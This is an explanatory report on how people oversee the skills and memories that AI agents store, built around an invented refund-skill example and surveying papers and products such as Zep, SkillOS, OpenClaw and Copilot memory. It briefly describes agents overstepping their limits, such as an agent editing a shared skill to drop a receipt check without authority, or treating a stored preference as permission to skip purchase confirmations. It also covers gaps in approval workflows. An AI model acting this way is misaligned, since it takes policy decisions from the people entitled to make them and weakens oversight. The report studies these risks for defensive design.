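# Human oversight of the knowledge and skills that AI agents store

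## What do agents store, and what does oversight of it mean?

An AI agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with tools to carry out multi-step tasks, such as repairing a program, booking a trip, or answering a customer's complaint. Many agents keep a written store between tasks. It holds notes on past work, facts about customers or projects, and procedures for recurring kinds of task. People write some of this material, and agents write and revise a growing share. Human oversight of the store means the ways people control what is added to it and what changes in it.

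Agents need a store because a language model has no lasting memory of its own. It takes in text and produces text, but it cannot edit a file, run a test or remember yesterday's session, as *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out. Software around the model, called the harness, fills these gaps. The model receives a task, reasons about it and requests a tool call, such as reading a file or running a command. The harness carries out the call and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is done. *SkVM* (2026), a paper on running the same skills under different models, names Claude Code, OpenCode and OpenClaw as widely used harnesses.

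*What makes a harness a harness* (2026) sets four conditions for calling something a harness: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface through which the model can change something outside itself; management of what enters and leaves the model's context; and at least one control mechanism. Under the paper's test, a mechanism counts as a control only if it works whether or not the model cooperates. A cap on the number of tool calls qualifies, but a line printed to a log does not, because the run continues unchanged. By the same test, the instruction "ask a manager before you edit this file" is only a request to the model, while a harness that blocks the edit until a manager has agreed is a control.

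A model's context window is the text it can take in at one call. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) trace its growth from about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to more than 100,000. They argue that it is still necessary to choose what goes in, because models use long inputs unevenly and often miss information in the middle. The window also empties when the session ends, so anything an agent will need later must be stored elsewhere.

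An agent's knowledge could sit in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but Zhou and colleagues list three drawbacks. Changing a single fact, such as the name of a head of state, takes retraining or a patch that may disturb other abilities. Finding out why a model behaved as it did is hard because the relevant knowledge is spread across billions of parameters. And one set of weights has to serve millions of users with different histories. A written store has none of these problems. A person can open the file, read a sentence, and correct or delete it, which makes it possible to approve changes one at a time. An agent with write access can change the sentence just as easily.

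### Episodes, facts and procedures

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) introduced the field's usual division of memory, borrowed from cognitive science. Working memory holds the information available to the agent during the current task. Long-term memory is divided into episodic memory for past experiences, semantic memory for facts, and procedural memory for ways of doing things.

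For example, a company might use customer-service agents to handle refunds. An episodic record might read "order 1182, €34, receipt seen, refund paid on 3 March". A semantic entry might read "customers may return goods within 30 days". The procedure is the refund routine: find the order, check the receipt, check the deadline, pay, and write to the customer.

Agents move material between these stores, and the move can change the material's status. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that has processed hundreds of similar requests and consolidates them into a rule that customers who received damaged items within seven days are eligible for express replacement. For the paper, the hard question is when an episode should become general knowledge. Another difficulty is that the agent has turned records of what happened in past cases into a statement of what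 customers are entitled to, which is normally decided by whoever sets the company's policy.

The kinds of memory also need different upkeep. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a fact should remain until newer evidence replaces it, whereas the memory of a single experience may fade unless it becomes a lasting pattern. The 2023 paper warned that writing to procedural memory is "significantly riskier" than writing to the other two kinds, because it can easily introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions.

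That warning concerned agents that rewrite their own program code. Much procedural memory is now ordinary prose in a text file, which makes it harder to distinguish from stored facts. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of lasting state in agents, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) observe that a skill, a fact and an episode are often the same kind of object, distinguished only by a tag. So a company that guards its procedures but leaves its fact file open has little protection. For example, the entry "small orders do not need a receipt", filed as a fact, can change the next refund just as an edit to the refund routine can.

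### What a skill looks like on disk

A stored, reusable procedure of this kind is called a skill, though the term is loose. Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, counts at least six things that papers call skills, among them Python functions, short lessons in plain language and small sets of extra model weights. The form that matters most here is a folder of readable files. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, presented this form in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and released it as an open standard in December 2025. Anthropic compares writing a skill to putting together an onboarding guide for a new hire.

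The invented company's refund skill could look like this:

```
refund-handling/
├── SKILL.md
├── scripts/
│   └── check_receipt.py
└── references/
    └── return-policy.md
```

Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only a SKILL.md file; scripts, reference documents and templates are optional. The file opens with a short header, which must contain a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024 characters that covers what the skill does and when to use it. Free-form instructions follow.

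The agent reads skills in stages. The harness first loads only the name and description of every installed skill, at roughly 100 tokens each. If the agent judges a skill relevant to the task, it reads the full SKILL.md, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. It opens further files only when the task requires them. In Anthropic's example, Claude reads the main file of a skill for PDF documents, then a separate file about filling in forms, and then does the user's task. For a hundred skills, the names and descriptions take up about 10,000 tokens, while the full SKILL.md files could take up to 500,000 even within the recommended limit.

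Staged loading affects what reviewers need to check when a skill changes. The description determines when the agent uses the skill, so widening it from "refunds" to "refunds, exchanges and store credit" applies the unchanged instructions to new situations. The agent can also run a script without reading it into its context, and a reviewer who reads only the prose will miss what the code does. An experimental header field lists tools that the skill may use without further approval, so an edit to a skill can also change its permissions.

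The format does little to show who vouches for a skill. Author and version are optional, and the specification defines no field for the evidence behind an instruction or the person who approved it. The official validation tool checks only the header and the naming rules, so a skill with a disastrous refund policy can pass.

### A definition in four parts

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of agent skills, give a formal definition that does not depend on any file format. A skill is a tuple

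S = (C, π, T, R).

C is the condition of use. It takes the agent's current observation and goal, and returns 1 if the skill applies and 0 otherwise. In practice, many systems compute a score between 0 and 1 and set a threshold. The procedure, π, takes the current observation and the history so far and returns the next step, which may be a single action or a call to another skill. T is the stopping condition, which returns 1 when the skill has finished, whether it succeeded or failed. R is the interface, which consists of the skill's name, the inputs it needs and the outputs it returns.

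The survey argues for these four parts by removing each in turn. Without C, nothing indicates when the procedure applies. Without T, a skill that calls it has no signal to resume. Without R, no program can call it, and without π, only a label remains. The scheme follows the "options" of reinforcement learning, which are multi-step actions with a starting condition, a policy and a stopping condition; the survey adds the interface. The scheme also distinguishes skills from tools and plans. A tool performs one operation on request, and a plan usually serves one task and is not kept, whereas a skill persists and carries its own conditions of use.

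For the refund skill, C holds when a customer wants a refund for an order. π is the routine from finding the order to writing the letter. T is met when the payment has gone through or the case has passed to a human colleague. R takes an order number and an amount and returns a confirmation. Deleting the receipt check changes only π. The skill keeps its name, responds to the same requests and returns the same confirmation, so the change is invisible from outside.

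Other surveys define a skill differently. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a main document, a set of resources and the conditions of use. This definition is closer to the folder stored on disk and has no separate stopping condition. Li keeps the four parts but finds them adequate only for a library that never changes. For a library that does change, he adds three more: how the skill can be edited, how a new version can be checked, and which version replaced which.

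### Why a change to the store is not just another action

Li represents the history of a skill library as a series of states, L₁, L₂ and so on. An agent can use a skill without changing the library, but when it edits one, it moves the library to its next state and so changes "the store that future agents will read from".

Ding and colleagues explain that a designer can judge each task separately only if the agent forgets everything after each one. In that case, if the prompt was clean and the agent had permission for its tool calls, the designer can conclude that the agent behaved well. Once the agent carries state forward, the cause of a bad action may be something written months earlier, in a session with a different user. At the invented company, an agent that wrongly pays one refund has made one mistake, but if the mistake is in the shared skill, every agent that loads the skill will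 repeat it, for customers who had nothing to do with the original case.

The change can also happen without anyone noticing a decision. The same survey describes a user who likes fast checkout. Over many harmless turns, the agent comes to treat this stored preference as permission the user never gave, to skip confirmation of a purchase. The scope of the entry has grown, meaning it now applies in more situations.

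Ding and colleagues coded 435 works for the properties of stored state that each one addresses, and found that only 72 addressed who or what permits an entry to influence an action, compared with 160 that addressed whether an entry can be revised. The researchers consider the objection that most stored state is disposable and most agents serve a single trusted user, so elaborate permissions would not be worth the overhead. They concede this for short-lived state, but their argument applies to state that both lasts and has consequences, such as a shared skill that pays out money.

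Requiring approval for individual actions can still leave changes to an agent's stored knowledge unchecked. Claude Code, for example, asks for confirmation before destructive actions, and a company could require a manager's consent for any refund above €500. Neither safeguard would necessarily apply when an agent rewrites a line in a text file, or when it later issues a €30 refund based on that line.

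### The refund proposal, and three questions about oversight

Suppose the invented company's agents have paid forty small refunds in a row. They checked the receipt each time and found it in order, and no customer complained. One agent then proposes editing the shared skill to skip the receipt check for orders under €50.

The proposal has some evidence behind it, but less than it seems. All forty refunds took place with the check in force, and customers may behave differently once they learn that nobody asks for receipts. Even if the forty were a random sample, finding no bad receipts among them would not rule out, at the usual 95 per cent level, that 7 per cent of such claims are bad. Far better evidence would still not address other reasons the company may have for wanting receipts, such as its accounts, its auditors, or a decision someone in finance made years ago. Nor would it change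 the fact that nobody with authority over refunds has allowed the new rule.

"Oversight" of such a proposal can refer to who proposes the change, who decides on it, or whether the decision comes before or after the change is in use. Discussions often conflate these questions, but their answers vary independently.

Here an agent proposes the edit after a learning process with several steps, though a refund clerk could have suggested the same one. The source of an edit affects which errors to expect, but it does not determine who should approve it for the store. A clerk's draft may need a manager's consent just as much as an agent's draft does.

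Existing designs differ in how they decide whether a change to memory takes effect. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, includes a workflow in which the agent proposes a write, the system shows a human reviewer how it differs from the current state, and the write takes effect only if the reviewer approves. The paper contrasts this with Taheri's *Governed Memory*, a system that enforces its write policy automatically. The first design is human approval in the strict sense, because a person decides on the individual change. The second is automatic admission, although a person had to choose the policy. A single system can combine the two. By default, *memorywire* requires approval when an agent adds, deletes or merges entries, but not when an entry expires.

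The timing of oversight matters because agents keep using the store between reviews. If a manager reads the log of changes every Friday, an agent will have issued refunds under Monday's edit for four days before she sees it. She can quickly restore the old file, but the payments are harder to undo. Ding and colleagues note that there is often no literal way to reverse such outside effects, so the company can only try to compensate for them.

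| Who proposes | Who decides | When | What happens to the receipt check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Refund manager | Before use | It stays until the manager agrees to drop it |
| Agent | Automatic test on past refunds | Before use | It may go, on the strength of forty clean cases |
| Agent | Refund manager | After use | It goes at once, and returns if the manager objects |
| Agent | Nobody | Never | It goes at once, until somebody happens to notice |
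| Refund clerk | Refund manager | Before use | It stays until the manager agrees to drop it |

The top row is probably the safest for this proposal, but that doesn't mean a company should treat every change to its store the same way. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) argues that agents need a person when the work requires human authority, judgement of the context or clarity about what somebody intended, and that routine work within agreed limits should go ahead without one. This is partly for speed and partly because reviewers can do worse work when requests for approval come too often or under time pressure. A manager who has already approved sixty corrected spellings and updated phone numbers that morning may not read the proposal about receipts with much care.

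## How does an agent turn its work into a stored skill?

A proposal like the one about receipts usually comes out of a cycle. An event starts the cycle, the harness gathers records of past tasks, a model drafts a change from them, and a rule determines whether the change enters the skill library. Agents then use the stored skill in later tasks, and further rounds of the cycle revise it, merge it with others or remove it.

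Li gives a formula for the step from one state of the library, L(t), to the next:

L(t+1) = Apply(u(t), L(t))

Here u(t) stands for the edits that the system has chosen. The choice depends on a trigger, such as a failed task, a timer or a user's own edit, and on a learning signal, such as a test result or a written critique. Each edit first produces a candidate version, S*, which agents cannot yet load. An admission rule, A, then returns 1 or 0:

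- if A(S*) = 1, the candidate enters L(t+1);
- if A(S*) = 0, L(t+1) keeps the old version.

A test, a model or a person can set A. If A is always 0, the library never changes. If A is always 1 and the agent keeps adding skills, the library becomes what Li calls an unfiltered append-only store. Some systems also have outcomes in between, such as admission on trial or quarantine.

Li distinguishes ten kinds of edit. The examples here come from the invented company's library.

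| Edit | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Inserts a new skill | A routine for lost parcels |
| Refine | Changes the content but not the interface | The refund routine loses its receipt check |
| Merge | Combines skills | Refunds and exchanges become one routine |
| Split | Divides a skill into parts | The receipt check becomes a skill of its own |
| Prune | Removes or quarantines a skill | The routine for a closed shop goes |
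| Distil | Compresses past runs into a skill | Forty refunds become a written routine |
| Abstract | Turns a concrete procedure into a template | "Refund a kettle" becomes "refund an appliance" |
| Compose | Chains skills together | Refund the item, then order a replacement |
| Rewrite | Changes the content and possibly the interface | The refund routine now also needs a customer number |
| Rerank | Changes which skills come up first in a search | A quick refund routine moves ahead of the full one |

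Few systems support all ten. Reranking is the easiest to overlook because it can change which routine agents follow without changing any file, so a manager who compares the old and new text will find no difference.

### From finished tasks to a draft

The trigger for drafting determines what an agent can propose. *Evo-Harness* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that waits for a batch of tasks, normally 16, and drafts lessons only from those that failed or drew negative feedback. If an agent processed forty refunds without either, the system would draft nothing from them. The paper's rationale is that failures show the limits of the agent's abilities, while successful runs may contain details that matter to only one task.

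Zep Agent Skills, a commercial service, by contrast builds new skills only from successes. It can start a round of skill-building on a schedule, on request, or whenever a task ends (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026, *Learning by Doing*). A person may never see a round start, but whoever configures a system decides whether it learns from failures, successes or both.

A stored skill starts from a trace, the record of one attempt at a task. A Zep trace holds the objective, the model's turns, the tool calls and their results in order, and the reported outcome. Zep separately records how well that outcome has been verified. An agent can submit only a self-report, which does not count as strong evidence. A person with the right permission can verify an outcome, as can a tool or outside system that the customer has registered for that purpose. A failed attempt and its successful retry count as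 one piece of support.

People can therefore decide whose verdicts count, and they can check what the system read. Each round lists the traces it used and those it left out, so a reviewer can tell missing evidence from evidence that did not support the draft. Chalef and colleagues acknowledge that the service confirms who sent a verdict but cannot prove the verdict true. At the invented company, the payment system could confirm that a refund went through, but not that the customer was owed one.

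Wei and colleagues measured how much the source of the verdict matters. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software faults, and CL-Bench, a set of 1,899 reasoning tasks.

| Feedback used for learning | CL-Bench | SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 29.5% | 63.7% |
| The model's own judgement | 28.0% | 61.7% |
| Pass or fail from the environment | 29.9% | 67.3% |
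| Detailed error messages and test results | 34.0% | 67.0% |

Learning made the model slightly worse on both the software faults and CL-Bench when it judged its own work. A verdict from outside the model helped on the software faults even without an explanation, but nearly all of the gain on CL-Bench depended on the details given with the verdict.

Next, a model turns traces into a draft skill. Agent Workflow Memory, a system from 2024, drew reusable routines from past runs and replaced specific values with general ones. In Zep, a model in the role of "Reflector" does similar work. It may propose a new skill, a patch to an existing one, a merger of skills, or no change, and it may also report that new evidence conflicts with a stored skill. Every claim in a proposal must cite events in the traces, and ordinary code checks that those events exist. A second model role, the "Curator", then judges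 whether the cited events support each claim. Failed attempts may support a warning, but never a step in the procedure.

The receipt proposal would be a hard case for this method. No trace shows a refund properly paid without a receipt check, so there is no evidence to cite for a routine that omits the check. But deleting a step leaves no sentence for the Curator to test, and forty valid receipts could be mistaken for evidence that the check is unnecessary. A human reviewer would have more information than the agent, because Zep produces a full version of each skill that marks the evidence for each field, and a shorter version for agents that leaves out the citations.

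### What lets a draft into the library

Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, stored its skills as programs. It ran each program in the game and kept it if the result passed Voyager's own check. No person decided which programs to keep, and there was little need for that because a bad program did no harm outside the game. Chalef and colleagues cite Voyager and Agent Workflow Memory as evidence that procedures learned from experience can help agents succeed at tasks more often.

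Trying out a draft skill is harder in a business. Zep would need a safe copy of each customer's systems and the credentials for the customer's tools, which Chalef and colleagues consider impractical. Zep therefore judges a draft by the traces it came from. It scans for personal data, passwords and instructions that came from tool output, then checks the evidence, the conditions of use and any conflict with existing skills. Customers can also require a test, which they run themselves, and a draft that fails is rejected.

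The customer's settings determine how a candidate enters the library. In automatic mode, a candidate that passes every check enters directly, and one that fails a check needs human review before it can enter. In manual mode, a person must approve every candidate. A customer can also combine the two by requiring approval only for skills that use certain tools, such as the tool that pays out money at the invented company. The approval must come from an authenticated person, so an agent that holds a software key cannot approve its own draft. The reviewer accepts or rejects related changes as a group, so that nobody approves a new rule while leaving out the conflict it creates.

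Chalef and colleagues made automatic mode the default so that a new skill could help on the next run. They used it in all their experiments, so they did not measure the benefits or drawbacks of human approval. Claude Opus 5.5 first attempted a set of tasks, Zep compiled skills from its successful attempts, and three cheaper models then attempted the same tasks with and without the skills. The skills raised the success rate in all 26 combinations of model, reasoning effort and benchmark, by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points.

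Most of that gain came from tasks that the stronger model had already solved. On simulated customer service for a bank, the cheaper models gained 17.0 points on tasks that Opus had solved in all four attempts and 0.6 points on tasks it had never solved. The study therefore supports the claim that skills help agents repeat known work, but it provides less evidence about new work. The researchers work for the company that sells the service.

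Their best evidence on new work comes from ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-only world. The small model Qwen3-8B learned from its own runs and then worked in rooms it had not seen. Its success rate rose from 42.8 to 75.4 per cent when the prompt contained the same worked example for every kind of task. When the example matched the kind of task, the rate rose only from 74.6 to 82.8 per cent, because the model already knew more of the procedure.

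In Evo-Harness, a curator model decides which draft skills enter the library. Each draft contains a lesson, the situation in which to use it, the evidence, and a hint about its scope. The curator compares the drafts with the existing library and accepts, merges or skips each one. It is instructed to prefer merging to adding a duplicate, and to consider whether the lesson would help with several unseen tasks. The library holds at most five general skills and five for each topic, so the curator has to weigh a new lesson against those already there. This limit could also help a person, because five short text files are far easier to read than several hundred.

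Wei and colleagues report gains on all five of their benchmarks when Opus 4.6 filled both roles. The largest gain was on command-line tasks, where success rose from 62.9 to 73.0 per cent, or nine more of the 89 tasks. The gain on web navigation was 3.75 points, or three more of the 80 tasks. They also ran Agent Workflow Memory on the same tasks, and it did worse than an agent without learning on four benchmarks and no better on the fifth. This test used a 2024 method with a 2026 model, on tasks that arrived one at a time, so it does not overturn the earlier findings.

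A skill library that helps one model can hurt another. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 58.0 per cent of software faults without stored skills, 55.3 per cent with skills it had curated itself and 55.7 per cent with skills curated by Opus 4.7. A company that approves a skill after watching one model use it would need to check the skill again before moving it to a cheaper model.

### Training the curator

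*SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains one model, the curator, to manage a folder of Markdown skills, while a second model, which is kept fixed, carries out tasks. After each task, the curator reads the trace, related skills and a verdict on whether the task succeeded. It then inserts, updates or deletes skills, and the edits take effect at once. In the notation above, A is 1 for every valid command, and the system relies on training to make the curator's edits good.

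The training method is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it earns more of a numerical reward. The difficulty is that a good edit pays off only later, when another task needs it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore sort tasks into groups that call for related skills. Each group starts with an empty library, the curator edits the library after every task, and success on the later tasks shows whether the edits were useful. The full reward is

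r = r(task) + 1.0 · r(call) + 0.1 · r(quality) + 0.05 · r(brevity)

The first term of the reward is the share of tasks that succeed, excluding the first task because the curator could not have influenced it. The other terms are the share of commands that are valid, another model's score for the content of the skills, and a measure that rises as the library gets shorter relative to the text the curator has read. The method samples several complete editing histories for the same group of tasks and reinforces the choices made in histories with above-average rewards.

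On ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 47.9 per cent of tasks without memory, 53.1 per cent with an untrained curator and 61.2 per cent with the trained one. The best competing memory method reached 55.7 per cent. The trained result varied by 4.6 points between runs, so the lead over that method is less certain than the gain over no memory. Training the curator on random sequences instead of related groups reduced success to 57.3 per cent, a larger loss than from removing either the quality or the brevity reward.

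When Qwen3-8B did the tasks, the small curator model outperformed the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached only 50.7 per cent as curator. When Gemini did the tasks, the two curators were almost level, at 80.2 and 79.3 per cent. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that a strong model may write skills that a weaker one cannot use well. During training, the small curator shifted from inserting skills towards updating them, and it rarely deleted any.

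A person can read the skill files in SkillOS at any time, but edits don't wait for a person's approval. People control the process earlier, by choosing the tasks and the weights in the reward. If the company counted every paid refund as a success, training would not reward the curator for keeping the receipt check, and the brevity term would slightly favour dropping it.

### Storage, retrieval and later changes

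The system must keep its reason for admitting each skill to the library. Li argues that later maintenance cannot sensibly revise or remove a skill without a record of the trace, test or signal that justified it. Zep stores every admitted version permanently, with links to its evidence, and creates a new version when someone restores an old one. If a person deletes a trace, every skill that cites it immediately becomes unavailable, and the service then tries to repair those skills without that evidence.

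Agents must also find the right skill. Li reports that selection from an unsorted list can get worse once a library reaches tens to hundreds of skills, because new entries add distractions faster than they add useful choices. Zep narrows the search by conditions such as task type and available tools. It then multiplies how well the words match by a weight based on past results:

w = (k · n/(n+1) + s) / (k + t)

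In this formula, n is the number of separate tasks that supported the skill when the service compiled it, t is the number of later uses with a verified outcome, and s is how many of those succeeded. The constant k sets how much weight the original support gets relative to later experience. With k at 4, for example, a skill supported by one task starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.29 after three verified failures in a row.

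A separate trust value uses the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate, so a few lucky successes do not produce a high value. One success in one attempt gives about 0.21, five in five about 0.57, and forty in forty about 0.91. The service labels a skill "established" when its trust value is above a threshold that the customer sets. Chalef and colleagues point out that these figures link outcomes with skills but do not show that a skill caused the success. The weights also change without anyone's approval, so agents may stop choosing a skill that a manager approved a few months earlier.

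Changes to a skill can be provisional. Li describes PSN, a system that restructures its skills and undoes a change if success on three recent tasks falls by more than 20 per cent. A manager could use the same rule for edits whose effects show up quickly, but an edit that left out a receipt check might not cause visible trouble until the accounts were due.

Merging two procedures can lose information even when both were correct. In one family of tasks in the Zep experiments, one version asked for songs that a user had "liked and downloaded" and another for songs "liked or downloaded". The compiler kept only one rule when it merged the two procedures, and two of the nine combinations of model and effort then did worse on those tasks with skills than without. A person who saw both source tasks beside the merged text could have caught the one-word difference.

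Whether a skill is retired usually depends on whether agents use it. Zep can automatically retire a new skill that no agent uses, although the company can still read and restore the old version. This rule helps clear out clutter, but it could also retire the invented company's procedure for a product recall, because no agent would use it until there was a recall.

### Defects that belong to the whole library

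Some faults appear only when skills have to work together. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) calls them "skill technical debt", after the software term for shortcuts and neglected upkeep that make later work harder. Two copies of a routine may both work but compete in every search. A skill may refer to a version of a program that is no longer in use, or produce a file that the next skill cannot read. An agent may work around such a fault in one task, but the fault stays in the library for the next agent.

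SkillOps, their maintenance system, describes each skill by its preconditions, its operation, the output it produces, a check on that output, and its known ways of failing. It connects skills in a graph that shows which ones depend on others, which fit together and which duplicate each other. For every skill it then computes five values between 0 and 1: successful use (U), duplication (R), fit with neighbouring skills (C), failure rate (F), and whether a check on the output is missing (G). The health of the library is the average over all skills of

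w · [U + (1 − R) + C + (1 − F) + (1 − G)]

where w is the same for all five. If the diagnosis passes a threshold, fixed rules merge duplicates, repair failing skills, retire little-used copies, add missing checks, and insert converters between skills whose inputs and outputs do not match. Even for 2,000 skills, one pass needed only nine calls to a language model and cost about a quarter of a cent.

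Maintaining the skill library had a modest effect on other agents. Song and colleagues tested seven agents on 185 ALFWorld tasks, using the same 200-skill library before and after maintenance, with three different samples of skills. One agent did not improve, and the largest gain was 2.9 percentage points, or about five tasks. Agents that relied on search tended to gain more than those that planned with a model or a graph, perhaps because the planners already filtered out some unsuitable skills.

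As a complete agent with its own planner, SkillOps scored 79.5 per cent, compared with 70.6 per cent for the best alternative. Maintenance accounts for only part of this result, since the agent scored 71.9 per cent without maintenance and 15.7 per cent without the planning stage. In a separate test, an ordinary model-based planner also scored 79.5 per cent when both systems received the exact details of each task. The scoring compared written plans with a reference answer and did not require the agent to carry them out.

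The test conditions also favoured the repair method. For the larger libraries, Song and colleagues added deliberately damaged copies to 229 real skills, for example by deleting scripts or checks. Their rules restore a missing script by copying it from a skill with identical main text, if there is one. An old library at a real company may contain no intact copy. Two skills with the same main text can also have different descriptions, so merging them could change when agents use the skill, even if the merger looks harmless.

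Conflicting instructions are harder still, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that their rules can miss complex conflicts between skills. Zep's Curator checks for conflicts when it reviews a proposal. If it records one, the affected skill disappears from search until the conflict is resolved. If one refund skill allowed returns for 30 days and another for 14, removing the affected skill from search would stop agents from using a disputed rule, but someone who knows the company's policy would still have to say which figure is right.

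## Who decides whether a change is kept, and for what reasons?

Whether anyone asks that person depends largely on a setting. At the end of 2026, several agent products let agents change their own stores by default and gave people a way to inspect or reverse the changes. OpenClaw, a harness that users reach through a web page or chat services such as Slack, had the opposite default a few months earlier.

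### OpenClaw's move from approval to undo

OpenClaw's Skill Workshop holds the skills that an agent writes for itself. In late May 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Skill workshop plugin*, the feature was experimental and off by default. If a user switched it on, the agent's suggestions were queued as "pending" proposals, and no skill file changed until an operator approved a proposal. When OpenClaw launched the Workshop in June, it said that a request would produce "a pending Skill Workshop proposal, not a direct write into live skills".

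By 10 September the queue still existed, but the agent could apply its own proposals without approval unless an operator had changed a setting. According to OpenClaw, the optional approval prompt then showed the proposal's number and description, the skill's name, the number of supporting files and the length of the text. A refund manager who relied on this prompt could see the length of the new refund routine but miss that it no longer included the receipt check.

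The default soon changed again. ClawDocs' *Skill Workshop*, an unofficial guide, describes the stable release of October 2026, in which a background review edited the agent's skills directly and saved no earlier version. A user who wanted to approve every change had to alter two settings, one to make the review write proposals and another to stop the agent from applying them itself. A test version released on 15 October removed proposals altogether. Its upgrade command also switched off background learning for anyone who had chosen to review changes first.

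Under the rules in OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop* as of 28 November, every change to a learned skill takes effect at once by default, but OpenClaw first saves the previous version. Review before use is again available as an option. In this mode, the background review writes drafts, and the user can compare a draft with the skill's current text before applying it. Each agent's queue holds up to fifty drafts, and once it is full, further reviews save nothing. If the user neglects the queue, background learning therefore stops, but no draft takes effect. Even in this mode, the agent can change a skill directly when a user asks it to.

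OpenClaw also limits what the background review may do. A review becomes due after ten rounds of model work in a conversation, as OpenClaw's *Self-learning* explained on 27 November. The model rereads the conversation, can use only the skill-management tool, and can make at most one change. It may make that change only if a user corrected the agent's method, the agent found a non-obvious method by trial and error, or an existing skill contained a wrong, missing or outdated step. OpenClaw expects most reviews to change nothing.

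Forty uneventful refunds would not meet any of these three conditions, so they should not lead to the receipt proposal. But if a clerk tells the agent during a chat to stop asking for receipts on small orders, that corrects the agent's method, and the review could edit the refund skill a minute later. None of the conditions requires the clerk to have any authority over refund policy.

The checks on an ordinary edit cover its format, size and security. For instance, OpenClaw refuses a write that contains a password. It has a stricter procedure for a daily job that shortens one oversized skill. A separate model call compares the old and new text rule by rule to find any rules that the rewrite dropped or weakened. If it still finds any after one repair, OpenClaw keeps the original skill. A shortening that accidentally removed the receipt check would have to pass this comparison, but an ordinary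 edit that removed it as a "lesson" would not have to.

Users can reverse a change with an Undo button, by typing "undo" in the conversation, or by restoring a saved version. This works only if somebody notices the change in time. OpenClaw shows a notice in its own web interface, but notices in chat channels are off by default and unavailable in Slack. OpenClaw also keeps only the newest ten versions of each skill, so if an agent edited a skill every working day, the version from three weeks ago would be gone.

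OpenClaw's personal library, for groups that share one installation, has no draft stage. According to *Personal library authoring*, as it stood on 10 September, an agent creates or updates a skill for one person and publishes it after validation and a security scan. It may do so only while an authenticated person is taking part in the conversation, so scheduled jobs and background reviews cannot publish anything. A person has asked for the change, but nobody has to read the finished text before it is published.

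### Hermes Agent, Claude Code, Copilot and Langdock

Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, also writes skills without approval by default, including during a background review after a conversation. As of 24 October 2026, Nous Research's *Skills System* describes a setting that holds every such write until a person approves it. The user can list the waiting changes, view a full comparison for each, and approve or reject them individually or all at once. Chat apps truncate the comparison, so a reviewer using one may approve an edit after seeing only its beginning. Nous Research suggests the setting for small models that misjudge what they have learned, for secure environments, and for people who want to watch what the agent saves.

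Hermes checks skills from outside more strictly. It doesn't load the skills in a downloaded code project until the user has declared that project trusted. It also scans them and blocks any that the scanner rates as dangerous. These checks are a sensible defence against hostile instructions, but an agent doesn't need such permission to save a wrong lesson from its own work. Hermes can also edit skills in a folder that a whole team shares if its process has write access there. Nous Research advises teams to use file permissions if those skills must stay unchanged.

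In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, who decides by default depends on the file. People write CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that a team shares through version control, and Claude writes separate notes called auto memory. As of 24 November 2026, Anthropic also offers an audit in which Claude looks for outdated or conflicting instructions and reports the edits it would make, but changes nothing until the user asks. Auto memory has no such step. It was released on 26 February 2026, is on by default, and keeps its notes on one machine for one project, according to Claude Almanac's *Auto Memory (MEMORY.md)*, an unofficial guide. The notes are plain text files that the user can edit or delete, according to claudefa.st, another unofficial guide.

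A wrong note in auto memory mostly affects one developer, while a wrong line in CLAUDE.md can affect the whole team. But Claude reads both at the start of every conversation and treats both as context, which can influence what it does but doesn't bind it.

GitHub Copilot's memory automatically stores facts about a code repository, such as how the team formats its logs, and shares them among Copilot's coding agent, code reviewer and command-line tool. When GitHub (2026) released the first public preview on 15 January, users had to opt in. By 4 March, the memory was on by default for subscribers to the two individual plans, who could opt out (GitHub, *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026).

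GitHub Copilot postpones part of the decision about whether to keep a fact until the fact is needed. It stores each fact about a repository with references to the supporting code, and checks those references against the current branch before using the fact, according to GitHub's undated documentation. It creates these facts only when a user with write access to the repository is using Copilot. GitHub's engineers were most concerned about outdated, false and malicious memories. To test the design, GitHub (2026) deliberately stored facts that contradicted the code and gave them misleading references.

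This check can establish that the code still behaves a certain way, but not that anyone wants it to. If a bug in the invented company's refund program let refunds below €50 through without a receipt, "small refunds need no receipt" would pass the check. GitHub therefore went too far when it announced in March that, because of this check, Copilot never uses stale or inaccurate context.

People have some control over Copilot's memory. Since 26 May, the permission prompt for storing an entry has shown whether only the user or every contributor to the repository will be able to see it, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026). Repository owners can delete shared facts. Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* warns that asking the agent to forget a fact only votes it down and does not delete it. Copilot also deletes entries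 that nobody has used for 28 days.

Langdock, a platform on which companies build chats and agents, lets people share skills before anyone reviews them. As of 22 November 2026, a reviewer at a company using Langdock can see each skill's owner, audience, files and exact instructions, and the results of automatic compliance checks. An administrator can mark a skill as verified. Langdock doesn't yet have a button to approve, flag or disable a skill, so a reviewer who finds a bad one has to contact its owner, and agents can keep using the skill in the meantime.

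| System and date | What it stores | Who proposes | Default rule | View of differences | How to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, learned skills (28 Nov 2026) | Procedures for one agent | Agent, or a user who asks | Takes effect at once after format and security checks | For optional drafts, and between saved versions | Undo button, or one of the last ten versions |
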